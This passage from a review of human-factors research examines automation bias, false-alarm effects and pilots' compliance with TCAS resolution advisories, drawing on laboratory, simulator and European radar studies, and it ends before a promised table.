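In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some learned beforehand that they must check each one. None of this had a reliable effect. But students who also learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Their rate of omission errors didn't change, probably because an instruction reminded forewarned students to check, but they had no such reminder when the aid failed silently.

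*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's result only if "prevent" means "eliminate". The training reduced obedience to wrong instructions by a third, which would be a considerable improvement in most workplaces, although the students still obeyed 43% of them.

### What false alarms and misses teach

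A false alarm suggests that the next alert is less likely to be correct, so an operator who learns from it should comply more slowly or less often. A missed hazard suggests that silence is a less reliable sign of safety, so the operator should rely on it less and spend more time checking the raw instruments. If people learned only this, false alarms would affect only compliance and misses would affect only reliance.

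Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students tracked a target while watching a gauge, and had to work out by mental arithmetic whether its reading was within, say, 800 of 5,500. In each of 80 trials of 30 seconds, the gauge had an even chance of going out of range. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. Students in those two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

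The table gives each group's ability to tell real failures from harmless readings as *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing. When failures and harmless readings are equally common, a person with no bias toward either answer is right about 75% of the time at a d′ of 1.35 and 93% at a d′ of 3.

| Aid | Real failures announced | False alarms | Students' d′ |
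|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2.61 |

As the theory predicts, misses reduced only students' reliance on the aid. Students with the miss-prone aid accepted all of its alerts but only 82% of its correct silences, compared with 93% for the perfect aid.

False alarms had wider effects. Students with the aid prone to false alarms accepted just 35% of them, which shows that they were checking the gauge. They also tracked the target badly in the first seconds of each trial, before any alert had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid (too small a difference to be reliable in groups of eight) and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups. Like the perfect aid, this aid never missed a failure, so the students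 had no need to look at the gauge until an alert sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

Students may also have done the arithmetic early because they expected an alert. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and a student who knows that an alert is almost certain within 12 seconds, and that it will need checking, has good reason to start early. Their tracking would then suffer even if they fully trusted the aid when it was silent. The same explanation could fit an earlier eye-tracking study, cited by Dixon and colleagues, in which frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the raw instruments.

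Wickens and Colcombe found that false alarms could be better than misses. Twelve student pilots took part in each of two experiments. They tracked a target in the centre of a screen while a traffic display in the corner showed a new aircraft every ten seconds. About half of the aircraft would come within three nautical miles, and the pilots had to click on those. The automatic alert was wrong for about a quarter of the aircraft in both experiments. In the first, there were ten misses and ten false alarms per 80 aircraft. In the second, the researchers aimed for four misses and 16 false alarms.

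The pilots did better on both tasks in the second experiment. Their d′ for conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their tracking error fell by 11%. The theory predicts the better tracking, because a pilot who trusts the alerts can look at the traffic display less when there is no alert. The cry-wolf effect was slight. Responses took about nine seconds in both experiments, and the extra false alarms added about a second only under some conditions, such as when tracking was easy. Nine seconds is well over the five assumed for TCAS, but these pilots had to decide for themselves whether there was a conflict and which way to turn.

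The large gain in d′ is puzzling because the alert in the second experiment was only slightly more accurate. Wickens and Colcombe say that the improvement "remains to be explained". Different pilots flew in the two experiments, and 12 people is a small group. Wickens and Colcombe also report in their results that both compliance and reliance rose in the second experiment when the alert had a simple on-off form, but they say in their discussion that reliance fell. The better tracking agrees with the results section.

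The two studies' opposite conclusions about false alarms are unsurprising, given that about 70% of alerts were correct in the second traffic experiment, compared with 56% from the false-alarm aid in the gauge task. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems in which fewer than half the alerts are true. In these experiments, misses mainly affected reliance, consistent with the theory. False alarms affected compliance and often seemed to affect reliance too, though some of the apparent effect on reliance may be preparation for the next alert.

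### When an aid does more harm than good

In the gauge task, students with no aid did better on both jobs than the average of the two groups whose aids were right 60% of the time. An aid can evidently be so unreliable that people do better without it. Wickens and Colcombe, citing a review by Wickens and Dixon and an experiment by Maltz and Shinar, put the boundary at a reliability of around 75%, or a d′ of about 1.35. People may keep depending on an aid below that level. Skitka's figures, from a different task, gave a similar break-even point of about 80%.

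The boundary must vary with the person's ability. An aid that is right 75% of the time is of little use to someone who is right 95% of the time alone, but it may help someone who is too busy to look.

The percentage is also misleading when hazards are rare. The invented warning system in the previous section is right 98% of the time, but a broken system that never sounds would be right 99.9% of the time, because only one case in 1,000 is a hazard. The d′ figure avoids this problem. It is about 3.7 for the invented system, far above the boundary, even though 95.5% of that system's alerts are false.

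### Whether the pair beats the better partner

In principle, a person and an aid should do better together than either does alone, provided that they make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, the best possible combination has

d′(pair) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²).

Suppose a person with a d′ of 1.5 works with an aid whose d′ is 3. The person alone would be right in about 77% of evenly balanced cases and the aid in 93%. If they combined their judgements ideally, they would have a d′ of 3.35 and be right in about 95%. The gain over the aid alone is small, and the person can easily lose it by overruling the aid too often.

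*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a test in which people judged signals with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and also gave an estimate of its certainty. People and the aid together performed almost as badly as the least efficient models of how people might combine their own judgements with the aid's output. Pairs of humans combined their judgements much more efficiently. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with reliabilities of 85% and 96% improved people's judgements, but they note that in recent studies aided people fell well short of the best possible result.

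People relied too little on the aid in these experiments and too much in Skitka's, perhaps because the tasks differed. In the signal detection tasks, people had nothing else to do, so they examined every case and formed their own opinion, to which they probably gave too much weight. Skitka's students also had to track a target, and the aid let them avoid examining the gauges. If this explanation is right, the same person could overrule a correct warning about something they have examined and obey a false one about something they haven't.

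Skitka's students also added little to the aid's performance. With the aid, they handled an average of 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with the 88 it would have handled alone. The gauges were always right, and students without the aid handled nearly all of the 12 events on which it failed, so a student who combined the aid and the gauges well could have come close to 100.

### More automation, less work, harder recovery

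Besides sounding an alert, an aid can interpret the situation, recommend an action or carry it out. A pooled analysis covered 18 experiments that each compared lighter with heavier automation. More automation tended to go with better performance while the automation worked (average rank correlation 0.51), but with worse performance after it broke down completely and people had to take over (−0.34), and with lower situation awareness (−0.29). A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one. Workload also fell as automation increased, but less consistently.

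The harm was most likely to appear when the automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action. TCAS takes this step when it goes from a traffic advisory to a resolution advisory (RA). An RA is therefore the kind of automation that leaves people least prepared when it fails, although an RA lasts for seconds and the experiments studied machines that people had relied on for longer. Designers of collision warnings may still have to let the system choose the action, because a pilot with 25 seconds cannot work out the manoeuvre alone.

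Operators may use the attention freed by a lower workload for other tasks, even though it is supposed to go to checking the machine. They then know less about the hazard when the automation fails.

Other experiments increased the workload without changing the alert. Wickens and Colcombe made the tracking task unstable, which almost doubled the pilots' tracking error. The pilots responded more slowly to conflicts in one of the two experiments, but they identified conflicts about as accurately as before in both. The effect of the harder task also depended on the type of alert. Some alerts had a middle level, shown by an amber border or the word "traffic", to indicate uncertainty in cases close to the three-mile limit. In the first experiment, this extra information sped up responses when tracking was easy and slowed them when it was hard. In the second, it made pilots less accurate when tracking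 was hard.

### A human adviser against a machine

In all these experiments, the aid contradicted an instrument or the participant's own judgement. A pilot may instead hear a controller contradict TCAS. Pearson, Welk and colleagues studied a similar conflict in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, asking 126 students to pick the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map showing past bomb sites and enemy territory favoured one route, while an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another.

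Slightly more students followed the officer, but the difference was not significant. Their reported trust varied more than their behaviour. Students who thought the task riskier trusted the officer more (standardised regression coefficient 0.20), and those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (−0.23). A trusting disposition predicted trust in both advisers more strongly than perceived risk or workload did.

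Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether a machine deserves trust takes effort, which a busy person may prefer to avoid. But they did not increase anyone's workload in the experiment. They only asked students afterwards how demanding the task had been, and distrusting the map may itself have made the choice harder. The workload questionnaire also had poor internal consistency, probably because it asked about physical effort in a task that needed only a mouse. The researchers acknowledge that the map barely counts as automation, since it leaves the user to compare the routes.

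Earlier findings suggest the opposite. In an experiment with 40 people, Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and found that people relied more on the automation when the risk was high. Biros, Daly and Gunsch found that a higher workload went with more reliance on automation. These results can all be true, because people can trust a machine less but use it more when they have no time for anything else. The convoy experiment therefore doesn't show that a busy pilot will side with the controller.

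### Rare failures, unequal stakes and trained operators

Participants in these experiments saw an aid fail far more often than an airline pilot would. Skitka's aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, the unreliable aids in the gauge task every 75 seconds, and the traffic alert about every 40 seconds. An operator who has never seen a system miss anything in years of working with it has much less reason to keep checking, so the experiments probably understate complacency when no alert sounds. They may also understate the cry-wolf effect, because hazards were so common that most alerts were true even from the aids prone to false alarms.

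Whether a response is a mistake depends on the stakes. In the gauge task, a missed failure and a needless response each turned the screen red. The students could earn bonuses for good performance, so a mistake might cost them money, but it could not hurt anyone. If the two errors are equally bad, then under the decision rule from the previous section, a person should accept an alert only if it is more likely than not to be true. A student who dismisses an alert with a 30% chance of being correct is then behaving sensibly. A pilot for whom a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless response would be making a grave error by doing the same. The experiments can show that false alarms change behaviour, but not whether students who dismiss a doubtful gauge alert would also dismiss a collision warning.

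Delay also did little harm in these experiments. A student in the gauge task had at least 18 seconds to respond after a failure, and waiting did not reduce any margin of safety. In the traffic experiments, waiting may even have helped, since Wickens and Colcombe suggest that it gave conflicts more time to become obvious. They also point out that their tracking task probably demanded more visual attention than real flying does.

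Most of the participants were novices, but training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Professional pilots have also obeyed false warnings in simulators. Unlike student participants, they have procedures, a second crew member and knowledge of how the equipment fails.

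## Simulator experiments with professional pilots

Flight simulators let researchers expose professional pilots to a hazard that most will rarely or never meet, and repeat it exactly. Airline pilots learn to follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately, but in one simulator experiment they failed to fly the commanded manoeuvre after about 40% of RAs. Other pilots shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message, although they had five other indicators to check.

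### Pilots who changed the manoeuvre

In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, Pritchett and Hansman (1997) studied aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. These aircraft are closer together than at any other time in flight, and they can collide within seconds if one turns towards the other. Pilots keep each other in sight in clear weather, but in cloud controllers keep the aircraft apart, which at that time required runways at least 4,300 feet apart, or 3,000 feet with a special radar. A better warning system in the cockpit might have let airports use runways that were closer together in cloud.

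Eighteen airline pilots each flew 36 approaches in a simulator that performed roughly like a Boeing 737. They had no outside view, and on every approach another aircraft strayed towards them. It would have passed within 500 feet in some cases and about 1,500 feet away in others. On 24 of the approaches, an early version of TCAS gave alerts and commanded a climb or descent. On the other 12, the pilots had only a traffic display and chose their own manoeuvre.

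Pritchett and Hansman counted a manoeuvre as compliant if it achieved at least as much as the five-second, 0.25 g response that TCAS assumes, even if the pilot also turned. Pilots did not comply in 155 of 382 cases (41%). When TCAS gave no command, the pilots' own choices did not match what it would have commanded in about 75% of cases, so the commands changed what many pilots did.

Delay explains only part of this:

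| When the pilot reacted | Share of responses | Share of these that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the alert | 13% | 71% |
| Within 5 seconds | 66% | 61% |
| After 5 seconds | 20% | 33% |

Pilots were least likely to comply when they responded late, but there were few late responses. By calculation, about three-fifths of the non-compliant manoeuvres came from pilots who had reacted within five seconds. They noticed the alert and acted on it, but did not climb or descend as TCAS had commanded.

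TCAS never commands a turn, yet pilots turned on 68% of all approaches, and those who did not comply with its climb or descent commands turned more often than those who did. Pritchett and Hansman suggest that a pilot who had turned may have felt that the climb or descent was no longer necessary.

Disobedience seems to have made the pilots less safe, though the evidence is weaker than the report's summary implies. Pilots who received a command and followed it had near misses (under 500 feet) significantly less often than pilots who received none and did something TCAS would not have ordered. This comparison combines the benefit of having a command with the benefit of obeying it. Pilots also decided for themselves whether to comply, so a difficult encounter could have caused both the disobedience and the near miss. The alert helped even the pilots who changed the manoeuvre, who passed within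 1,000 feet of the other aircraft significantly less often than pilots who had no alert.

When these pilots ranked eight possible roles for the system, they preferred an alert together with a suggested or mandatory manoeuvre. They ranked having no alerts near the bottom, along with a system that would fly the manoeuvre itself.

The 41% is not a good estimate of what happens on ordinary flights. These pilots had averaged 15,200 flying hours and about seven real RAs each, or one every 2,200 hours, but they met a straying aircraft 36 times in this one experiment. They may have come to expect it, because on 17% of approaches they began to avoid the other aircraft while it was still on its proper course. The researchers had also told them to avoid it "by the safest means possible", which they may have taken as permission to improvise. In a 1993 questionnaire that Pritchett and Hansman cite, pilots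 reported intentionally not following 24.7% of TCAS commands.

### Judging by distance when the alert measures time

Pritchett and Hansman ran a second experiment to find out how people judge the danger without an alert. Of the 19 participants, only two were airline pilots, six others could fly, and 11 were students with no flying experience. Each participant used a joystick to keep the wings level in turbulence and pressed a button when an aircraft on a parallel approach, 2,000 feet away, seemed to be turning towards them. The pilots did no better than the students.

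On average, participants reacted when the aircraft were 1,346 feet apart laterally, and this distance was about the same on nearly all the collision courses. The timing of their reactions varied widely, from 34 seconds before the point of closest approach to 13 seconds after it. Participants were apparently watching the distance between the aircraft and paying little attention to how fast it was shrinking. Displays that showed the other aircraft's heading and predicted path did not change this.

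TCAS depends mainly on time. Other MIT researchers had designed a new alert for parallel approaches that depended on risk instead. It sounded when the chance of a collision reached one in 1,000 even if the pilot climbed and turned away. Pritchett and Hansman compared this risk-based rule with a fixed distance of 1,350 feet, which represented the participants' own judgement. For two of the collision courses, the rules gave these results:

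| Other aircraft's path | Fixed-distance rule | Risk-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Converging at 15° | 1,350 ft apart, 22 s before collision | 960 ft apart, 17 s before collision |
| Converging at 35° | 1,350 ft apart, 9 s before collision | 1,780 ft apart, 12 s before collision |

On the shallow course, a pilot who judges by distance sees danger five seconds before the alert sounds and may conclude that the system has failed to detect it. On the steep course, the alert sounds three seconds before the pilot sees any danger. The alert looks like a false alarm because the other aircraft is only 220 feet out of position at that point, and aircraft normally wander slightly from side to side on an approach. But a pilot who waits until the situation looks dangerous uses up a quarter of the remaining time.

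Judging by distance worked well on the shallow courses, where every participant reacted in time for at least one of six possible manoeuvres to work. When the other aircraft flew straight across at 45°, 91% of reactions came too late for any of the six manoeuvres.

Relative position can be misleading too. An aircraft directly alongside at the same speed looks threatening, but it would need an extreme manoeuvre to hit the pilot's own aircraft. If it turns inwards, some of its speed goes into moving sideways, so it tends to drop back and pass behind. A pilot may therefore be alarmed by an aircraft that is fairly safe and unconcerned about a more dangerous one slightly further ahead.

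The participants also preferred different manoeuvres from the ones that TCAS commands. They chose to turn away, with or without a climb, in 91% of cases and to climb straight ahead in 3%. Their choices would have led to a near miss in 23% of runs, compared with 43% if they had continued on course. A map seen from above may encourage turning because it shows horizontal distance as a picture and height only as a number.

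This experiment had no alerts, so it cannot show directly that a mismatch makes pilots disobey them. The first experiment, in which the airline pilots used several traffic displays, gives more direct evidence. An enhanced map showed the other aircraft's approach path as well as its position, and 17 of the 18 pilots liked this feature. Yet pilots disobeyed alerts significantly more often with the enhanced map than with the standard one, and had more near misses. Some said the enhanced map freed them from watching how quickly the other aircraft was converging, which TCAS relies on, so the map seems to have made them more confident in a worse rule.

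In a third experiment, with 12 participants who were not airline pilots, Pritchett and Hansman drew the alert's own rule on the map. People reacted closer to when the displayed rule would have triggered an alert. A shorter paper, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, reports that people agreed significantly better with alerts when the display matched the system's rule. In the full report, however, a matching display brought reactions closer to the risk-based alerts, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the distance-based alerts, reactions were significantly closer when the display showed either rule, including the wrong one. Seeing some boundary on the map may therefore have helped as much as seeing the correct one. Many reactions still came too late.

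A pilot who checks an alert before acting on it takes longer to respond, even when the check confirms the alert. Pritchett and Hansman point out that some of the pilots who obeyed TCAS may also have checked first, so the 41% may understate how common the habit is. Pilots have little reason to stop checking, since they rarely see a collision warning prove correct.

### False missile warnings

The laboratory experiments left open whether people would also respond more slowly to a doubtful alert if ignoring it could kill them. Cafarelli and Hansman (1998) came closer to this situation in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*. United States Air Force pilots flew combat and non-combat missions in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator with a sensor that warned of missiles. The researchers tested two levels of sensor automation and three false alarm rates.

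As false alarms increased, the pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred the lower level of automation and took longer to react, and more missiles hit them. Even the pilots who had little trust in the sensor chose to keep it on. Cafarelli and Hansman attributed this to the difficulty and danger of the task and the balance of drawbacks and benefits. The choice fits the decision rule for misses with serious consequences.

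The choice of a lower level of automation is harder to defend, because pilots survived more often with the higher level in the scenarios tested. Pilots may have judged the sensor by how often it was wrong and paid too little attention to how it helped when it was right. However, as false alarms increased, pilots reacted more slowly, chose a lower level of automation and were hit more often, so the extra hits could have come from the slower reactions, the lower level or both.

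Reaction time also rose less steeply at the higher false alarm rates, possibly because pilots who already check every warning have no extra checks to add when false alarms become more common.

A pilot has to perceive and understand a warning before reacting to it, so a slow reaction does not always mean distrust. *Cognitive Response Efficiency Under Varying Audiovisual Display Modalities of Flight Deck Warnings* (2025) describes a computer model of how people perceive four combinations of voice prompts and flashing messages. Simulator flights tested the model's predictions.

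### A false engine fire

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested automation bias in pilots as well as students. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the system that reports engine faults falsely reported a fire. The researchers had earlier reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire.

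Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

Under the decision rule, shutting down the engine could be the better choice even if the message was probably false, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while an uncontrolled fire can destroy it. However, these pilots could have quickly checked whether the message was true and, by their own account, they acted on insufficient evidence. They knew the correct answer when asked later, which suggests that telling pilots about other indicators does not ensure that they will use them when an alert sounds.

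Aviation Today describes another study in which 75% of crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist. The article treats the shutdown as an error. Crews with a paper checklist may have made it less often because they had to read the instruments themselves.

### Warnings that an instructor overruled

Some training requires pilots to ignore warnings. For example, a pilot practising recovery from a full stall may have to fly past the first stall warnings. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *When a warning light flickers on in the cockpit instrument panel* quotes an instructor who believes that students who learn to dismiss warnings will do so for the rest of their careers.

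Researchers tested this idea with two groups of 19 commercial pilots in a simulator of a twin-engine business jet. Both groups flew four training scenarios. One group flew them as briefed, while the other also encountered events that called for a response, such as a terrain warning, but was told by the instructor not to respond. All the pilots then flew four test scenarios. The researchers expected the pilots who had been told not to respond in training to respond late or ignore alarms, but they found no significant effect on objective measures of performance.

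This result is reassuring about a single session, but it does not rule out a modest effect. With 19 people in each group, a standard statistical test would reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations. The pilots were also already qualified and trained on only four scenarios, whereas the worry is mainly about what beginners learn over months.

The result does not contradict the missile experiment. Pilots learn from a false alarm that the machine can be wrong, but they don't learn this from an instructor's order to ignore a warning. Once the instructor stops giving the order, they no longer have that reason to ignore the warning.

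### Three stages of a decision

The researchers in these experiments mostly inferred pilots' thinking from their actions, but Pittorie, Nakushian and colleagues also asked pilots about it. Their paper, *Development of a theoretical model of pilot decision making with conflicting information* (2023), reanalyses an experiment in which 35 pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 each flew six short scenarios, half of which contained an information conflict. In each conflict, a tablet computer (an *electronic flight bag*) disagreed with the aircraft's navigation display or with the controller. The tablet lacked the certification that regulators require for the aircraft's own instruments.

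The analysis used 62 conflicts experienced by 25 of the pilots, all involving other aircraft or restricted airspace. Two researchers sorted the pilots' questionnaire and interview answers into categories, and a team of five settled any differences. They combined the results with earlier theories of decision-making to produce a model with three stages:

1. *Detection*. A pilot who looks at only one source, or looks at both without noticing that they differ, acts on the primary source, such as the navigation display.
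2. *Sense making*. A pilot who notices the conflict tries to work out why the sources differ and which is right, but only if there is enough information, time and mental capacity. If any of these is short, the pilot usually skips this stage.
3. *Decide and act*. The pilot tends to act on the source that shows the more life-threatening situation. If the risks are similar, the pilot follows company procedures and regulations. If those don't settle the matter either, the pilot acts on the more trusted source.

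Pittorie and colleagues counted 85 comments about what had influenced these decisions:

| Influence | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and procedures | 19 | The pilot had learned to use that source |
| Clarity of information | 18 | The display showed the hazard plainly |
| Knowledge of how a source works | 15 | The pilot could not verify its accuracy |
| Safety risk | 9 | The aircraft seemed in immediate danger |
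| Experience with the sources | 8 | The source had been wrong before |
| Experience with the situation | 7 | The pilot knew the airport |
| Stress and workload | 6 | There was no time to investigate |
| Risk of a violation | 3 | The aircraft might enter restricted airspace |

In one type of scenario, TCAS gave a traffic alert while the tablet showed the same aircraft in a different place. For example, TCAS might show it ahead and to the right while the tablet shows it on the left. A pilot whose airline forbids using the tablet for traffic may never look at the tablet, and would then act on TCAS without noticing that the two displays disagree.

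A pilot who sees traffic on both the tablet and TCAS has to work out whether there are two aircraft or one. The tablet's data might be late, or the TCAS bearing might be wrong. The controller could probably tell the pilot which it is, but a resolution advisory (RA) may follow within 10 to 15 seconds. If the radio is busy or the crew is preparing to land, the model predicts that the pilot will decide without asking. The pilot then acts on TCAS because it has given an alert and airline procedures favour it.

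The prediction changes if the tablet shows an aircraft on a collision course and TCAS shows it well clear. The pilot should then act on the tablet, even while believing it to be less accurate. Seven of the nine comments about safety risk described immediate danger or a cautious choice of this kind. This rough version of the decision rule can fail if the pilot avoids one aircraft by turning towards another. Sense making might reveal the second aircraft, but a pilot short of time would skip that step.

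The counts give only limited support for the order of the last stage, because pilots mentioned training and procedures about twice as often as safety risk, which comes first in the model. However, how often pilots mentioned a factor does not measure how much it mattered, and they may find it easier to cite rules than to talk about fear. They were also likely to talk about rules because the tablet they used was uncertified. In a survey of 108 pilots by the same research group, most also said that they trusted certified sources more.

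The claim that busy pilots skip sense making has even less support in these data. It rests on six comments about a lack of time and on earlier theory, because the experiment did not vary time pressure or workload. Pilots also gave many of their answers in interviews after all the flights, when they might have forgotten some of their reasoning. Pittorie and colleagues left out the navigation conflicts partly because pilots had responded differently to those lower-risk cases, so the model may not apply when the risk is low. They recommend testing the model with more pilots and other kinds of conflict.

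The model describes a choice between two accounts of a hazard. It applies less to a pilot who accepts that the hazard is real but dislikes the command. The pilots on parallel approaches could see on the traffic display that the other aircraft was coming towards them, as TCAS had warned, and many turned anyway.

### When pilots overrule and when they obey

The airline pilots changed commands that were usually justified, while Mosier's pilots obeyed a false fire message. Neither group knew at the time whether the alert was right, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference, but the evidence in front of them might. On the parallel approaches, the map continuously showed where the other aircraft was, so pilots could form an opinion before the alert sounded. Mosier's pilots had to look at other instruments to find evidence against the fire message. Pilots may therefore be more likely to overrule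 an alert when they already have a view of the hazard than when forming one takes extra work. The results with the enhanced map support this explanation, because the same pilots disobeyed more often when they had a display they liked better.

But the two tasks differed in other ways. Shutting down an engine after a fire warning follows a well-practised drill, whereas the alert on the approach commanded a climb or descent when many pilots preferred to turn. A better test would use one kind of alert, make it false half the time, and vary whether the contrary evidence is on the main display or somewhere pilots have to look for it.

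Pilots in both experiments treated the hazard as real. The airline pilots rarely ignored the approaching aircraft, but many chose their own way to avoid it. Mosier's pilots believed there was a fire and accepted the usual response to it. In Pittorie's model, pilots act on whichever source shows the greater danger, so the model predicts the same caution. In the missile experiment, however, repeated false alarms slowed pilots' reactions despite the danger.

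The effect of workload is less clear than theory suggests. The airline pilots complied about equally often whether they had been flying by hand or on autopilot before the alert. In the second parallel-approach experiment, participants judged the other aircraft about as well in heavy turbulence as in light, but they did so by neglecting to keep their wings level once the other aircraft began to stray, although they had been told to put that task first. This didn't endanger the simulated aircraft, because the joystick had no effect on its path, but a pilot landing by hand in cloud can't neglect the controls for ten seconds to study a traffic display.

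## Records of how operators responded to real alerts

Resolution advisories (RAs) are rare on real flights, whereas airline pilots in the parallel-approach simulator met a straying aircraft on every approach. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, reported one RA for every 6,567 flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

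When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder reports it to radar stations on the ground. Researchers can match these reports with the aircraft's altitude before and after the RA to find out what large numbers of crews did on ordinary flights. The recordings don't show what the pilots saw, believed or heard on the radio.

### Two ways to score the same flights

In the main European study, from EUROCONTROL (the European Organisation for the Safety of Air Navigation), Michalski and Drozdowski analysed 12 months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. They excluded RAs that lasted less than eight seconds, because these may end before a pilot can respond, and kept 1,176 that were the first in their encounter. Of these, 144 were instructions only to avoid certain rates of climb or descent. The transponder's report doesn't include those rates, so the researchers could not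 score the responses. Most of the rest (759) were "Level off" commands, which typically result from a fast climb or descent towards an assigned altitude. Another 270 were commands to climb or descend.

Michalski and Drozdowski scored the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the speed the RA requires. By this test, pilots followed 38% of the RAs correctly. They responded too weakly to 24% and too strongly to 4%, and flew in the opposite direction after 34%.

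In 2020, Drozdowski and Michalski attributed the "opposite" responses to Level off commands to pilots increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. This explanation is almost certainly wrong for most of these flights, because Method A ignores how the vertical speed has changed since the RA. An aircraft that is still climbing after "Level off" can count as opposite even if the pilot has already begun to reduce the climb.

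Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, a typical rate in these cases, when the RA sounds. In the standard pilot model that TCAS uses, the pilot starts to respond after five seconds and then reduces the climb rate by about 480 feet per minute every second. A pilot who responds exactly this way is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the RA sounds.

Method B corrects for this. It compares the change in vertical speed with the change that the standard pilot would have made by then. It allows a margin of 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data. It also separates weak responses from no measurable response. The table gives the results after eight seconds.

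| Response | Climb or descend, Method A | Climb or descend, Method B | Level off, Method A | Level off, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64 (24%) | 85 (31%) | 324 (43%) | 476 (63%) |
| Too weak | 164 (61%) | 104 (39%) | 83 (11%) | 214 (28%) |
| None | – | 63 (23%) | – | 31 (4%) |
| Opposite | 33 (12%) | 9 (3%) | 315 (42%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Excessive | 9 (3%) | 9 (3%) | 37 (5%) | 37 (5%) |

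Method A classifies 315 responses to Level off commands as opposite, while Method B classifies one that way. The finding that pilots flew a third of RAs in the wrong direction mostly reflects crews who had not yet finished levelling off. Across all types of command, 55% of responses were correct under Method B.

The share of correct responses rose with time for Level off commands but not for commands to climb or descend. By Method A, 43% of responses to Level off commands were correct after eight seconds, 63% after 12 and 64% after 16, counting only RAs that lasted that long. For commands to climb or descend, the figures were 24%, 26% and 19%. Excessive responses to all commands rose from 4% at eight seconds to 20% at 16, so some crews who started slowly may then have responded too strongly.

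A correct response to a Level off command is weak evidence that the crew obeyed it, because most of these crews were probably about to level off anyway. A crew that ignored the alert and flew to its assigned altitude could still be counted as responding correctly, perhaps a few seconds late. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots do this. Commands to climb or descend are a better test because they more often require a crew to leave its planned path.

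### Crews who made no measurable response

Method B found no measurable response to 63 of the 270 commands to climb or descend. Four seconds later, 22 of those resolution advisories had ended. Of the 41 crews whose advisory was still active, 36 had still not responded, four had moved in the wrong direction and one had begun a weak response, so these crews were evidently not just slow. By contrast, when a Level off command lasted at least 16 seconds, only 14 crews had not responded after eight seconds, and 11 of them had begun to respond after 12.

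The pilots also had slightly more time than the scoring suggests. According to Drozdowski and Michalski, an RA can begin up to three seconds before its report reaches the ground, so "eight seconds" may have been up to 11 seconds.

Michalski and Drozdowski observe that crews complied better when the aircraft was already moving in the commanded direction. Their counts contain a larger contrast:

| Aircraft's movement when told to climb or descend | RAs | Correct response | No response |
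|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the commanded direction | 151 | 58 (38%) | 30 (20%) |
| In the opposite direction | 81 | 25 (31%) | 9 (11%) |
| Level | 38 | 2 (5%) | 24 (63%) |

Crews who had to reverse direction usually started to, though often too weakly. Crews in level flight mostly did nothing. An aircraft in level flight is usually at the altitude its controller assigned, with the autopilot holding it there, so the crew may have been reluctant to leave that altitude. Radar data cannot confirm this, and 38 resolution advisories is a small sample.

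Another common explanation, that pilots ignore an RA because they can see the other aircraft, cannot account for most of the failures at cruising height. Such sightings should occur mostly at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly and are easier to spot. But by Method A, crews followed only 4 of 28 climb commands above 29,000 feet, compared with 11 of 61 below 10,000 feet. Sightings may explain some of the worst failures at low altitude, since opposite responses to climb commands were much more common below 10,000 feet (30%) than above 29,000 feet (7%).

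Airline crews did better than others. By Method B, they followed 59% of RAs correctly and did not respond to 6%, while crews of business aircraft followed 40% correctly and did not respond to 16%. Differences between aircraft types are less informative, because some types received a larger share of Level off commands, which all crews follow more often. Embraer regional jets, which received a larger share of these commands than the Airbus A320 family, had the highest rate of correct responses among the larger groups, at 72%, compared with 61% for the A320 family. On Level off commands alone, the rates were 76% for the Embraer jets and 73% for the A320 family.

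In 29 cases, a second RA commanded a climb or descent. Under Method A, the crews' responses to 18 of these counted as too weak or in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski call this particularly concerning, because a stronger or reversed command means the first manoeuvre isn't working. But they did not apply Method B to second RAs, so some of these crews may still have been carrying out a correct response.

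### How close the aircraft came

Whether these failures mattered depends on how far apart the aircraft were when they passed. Michalski and Drozdowski examined encounters in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically and the crew received only one RA. Combining their Method B results for climb and descend commands gives these averages:

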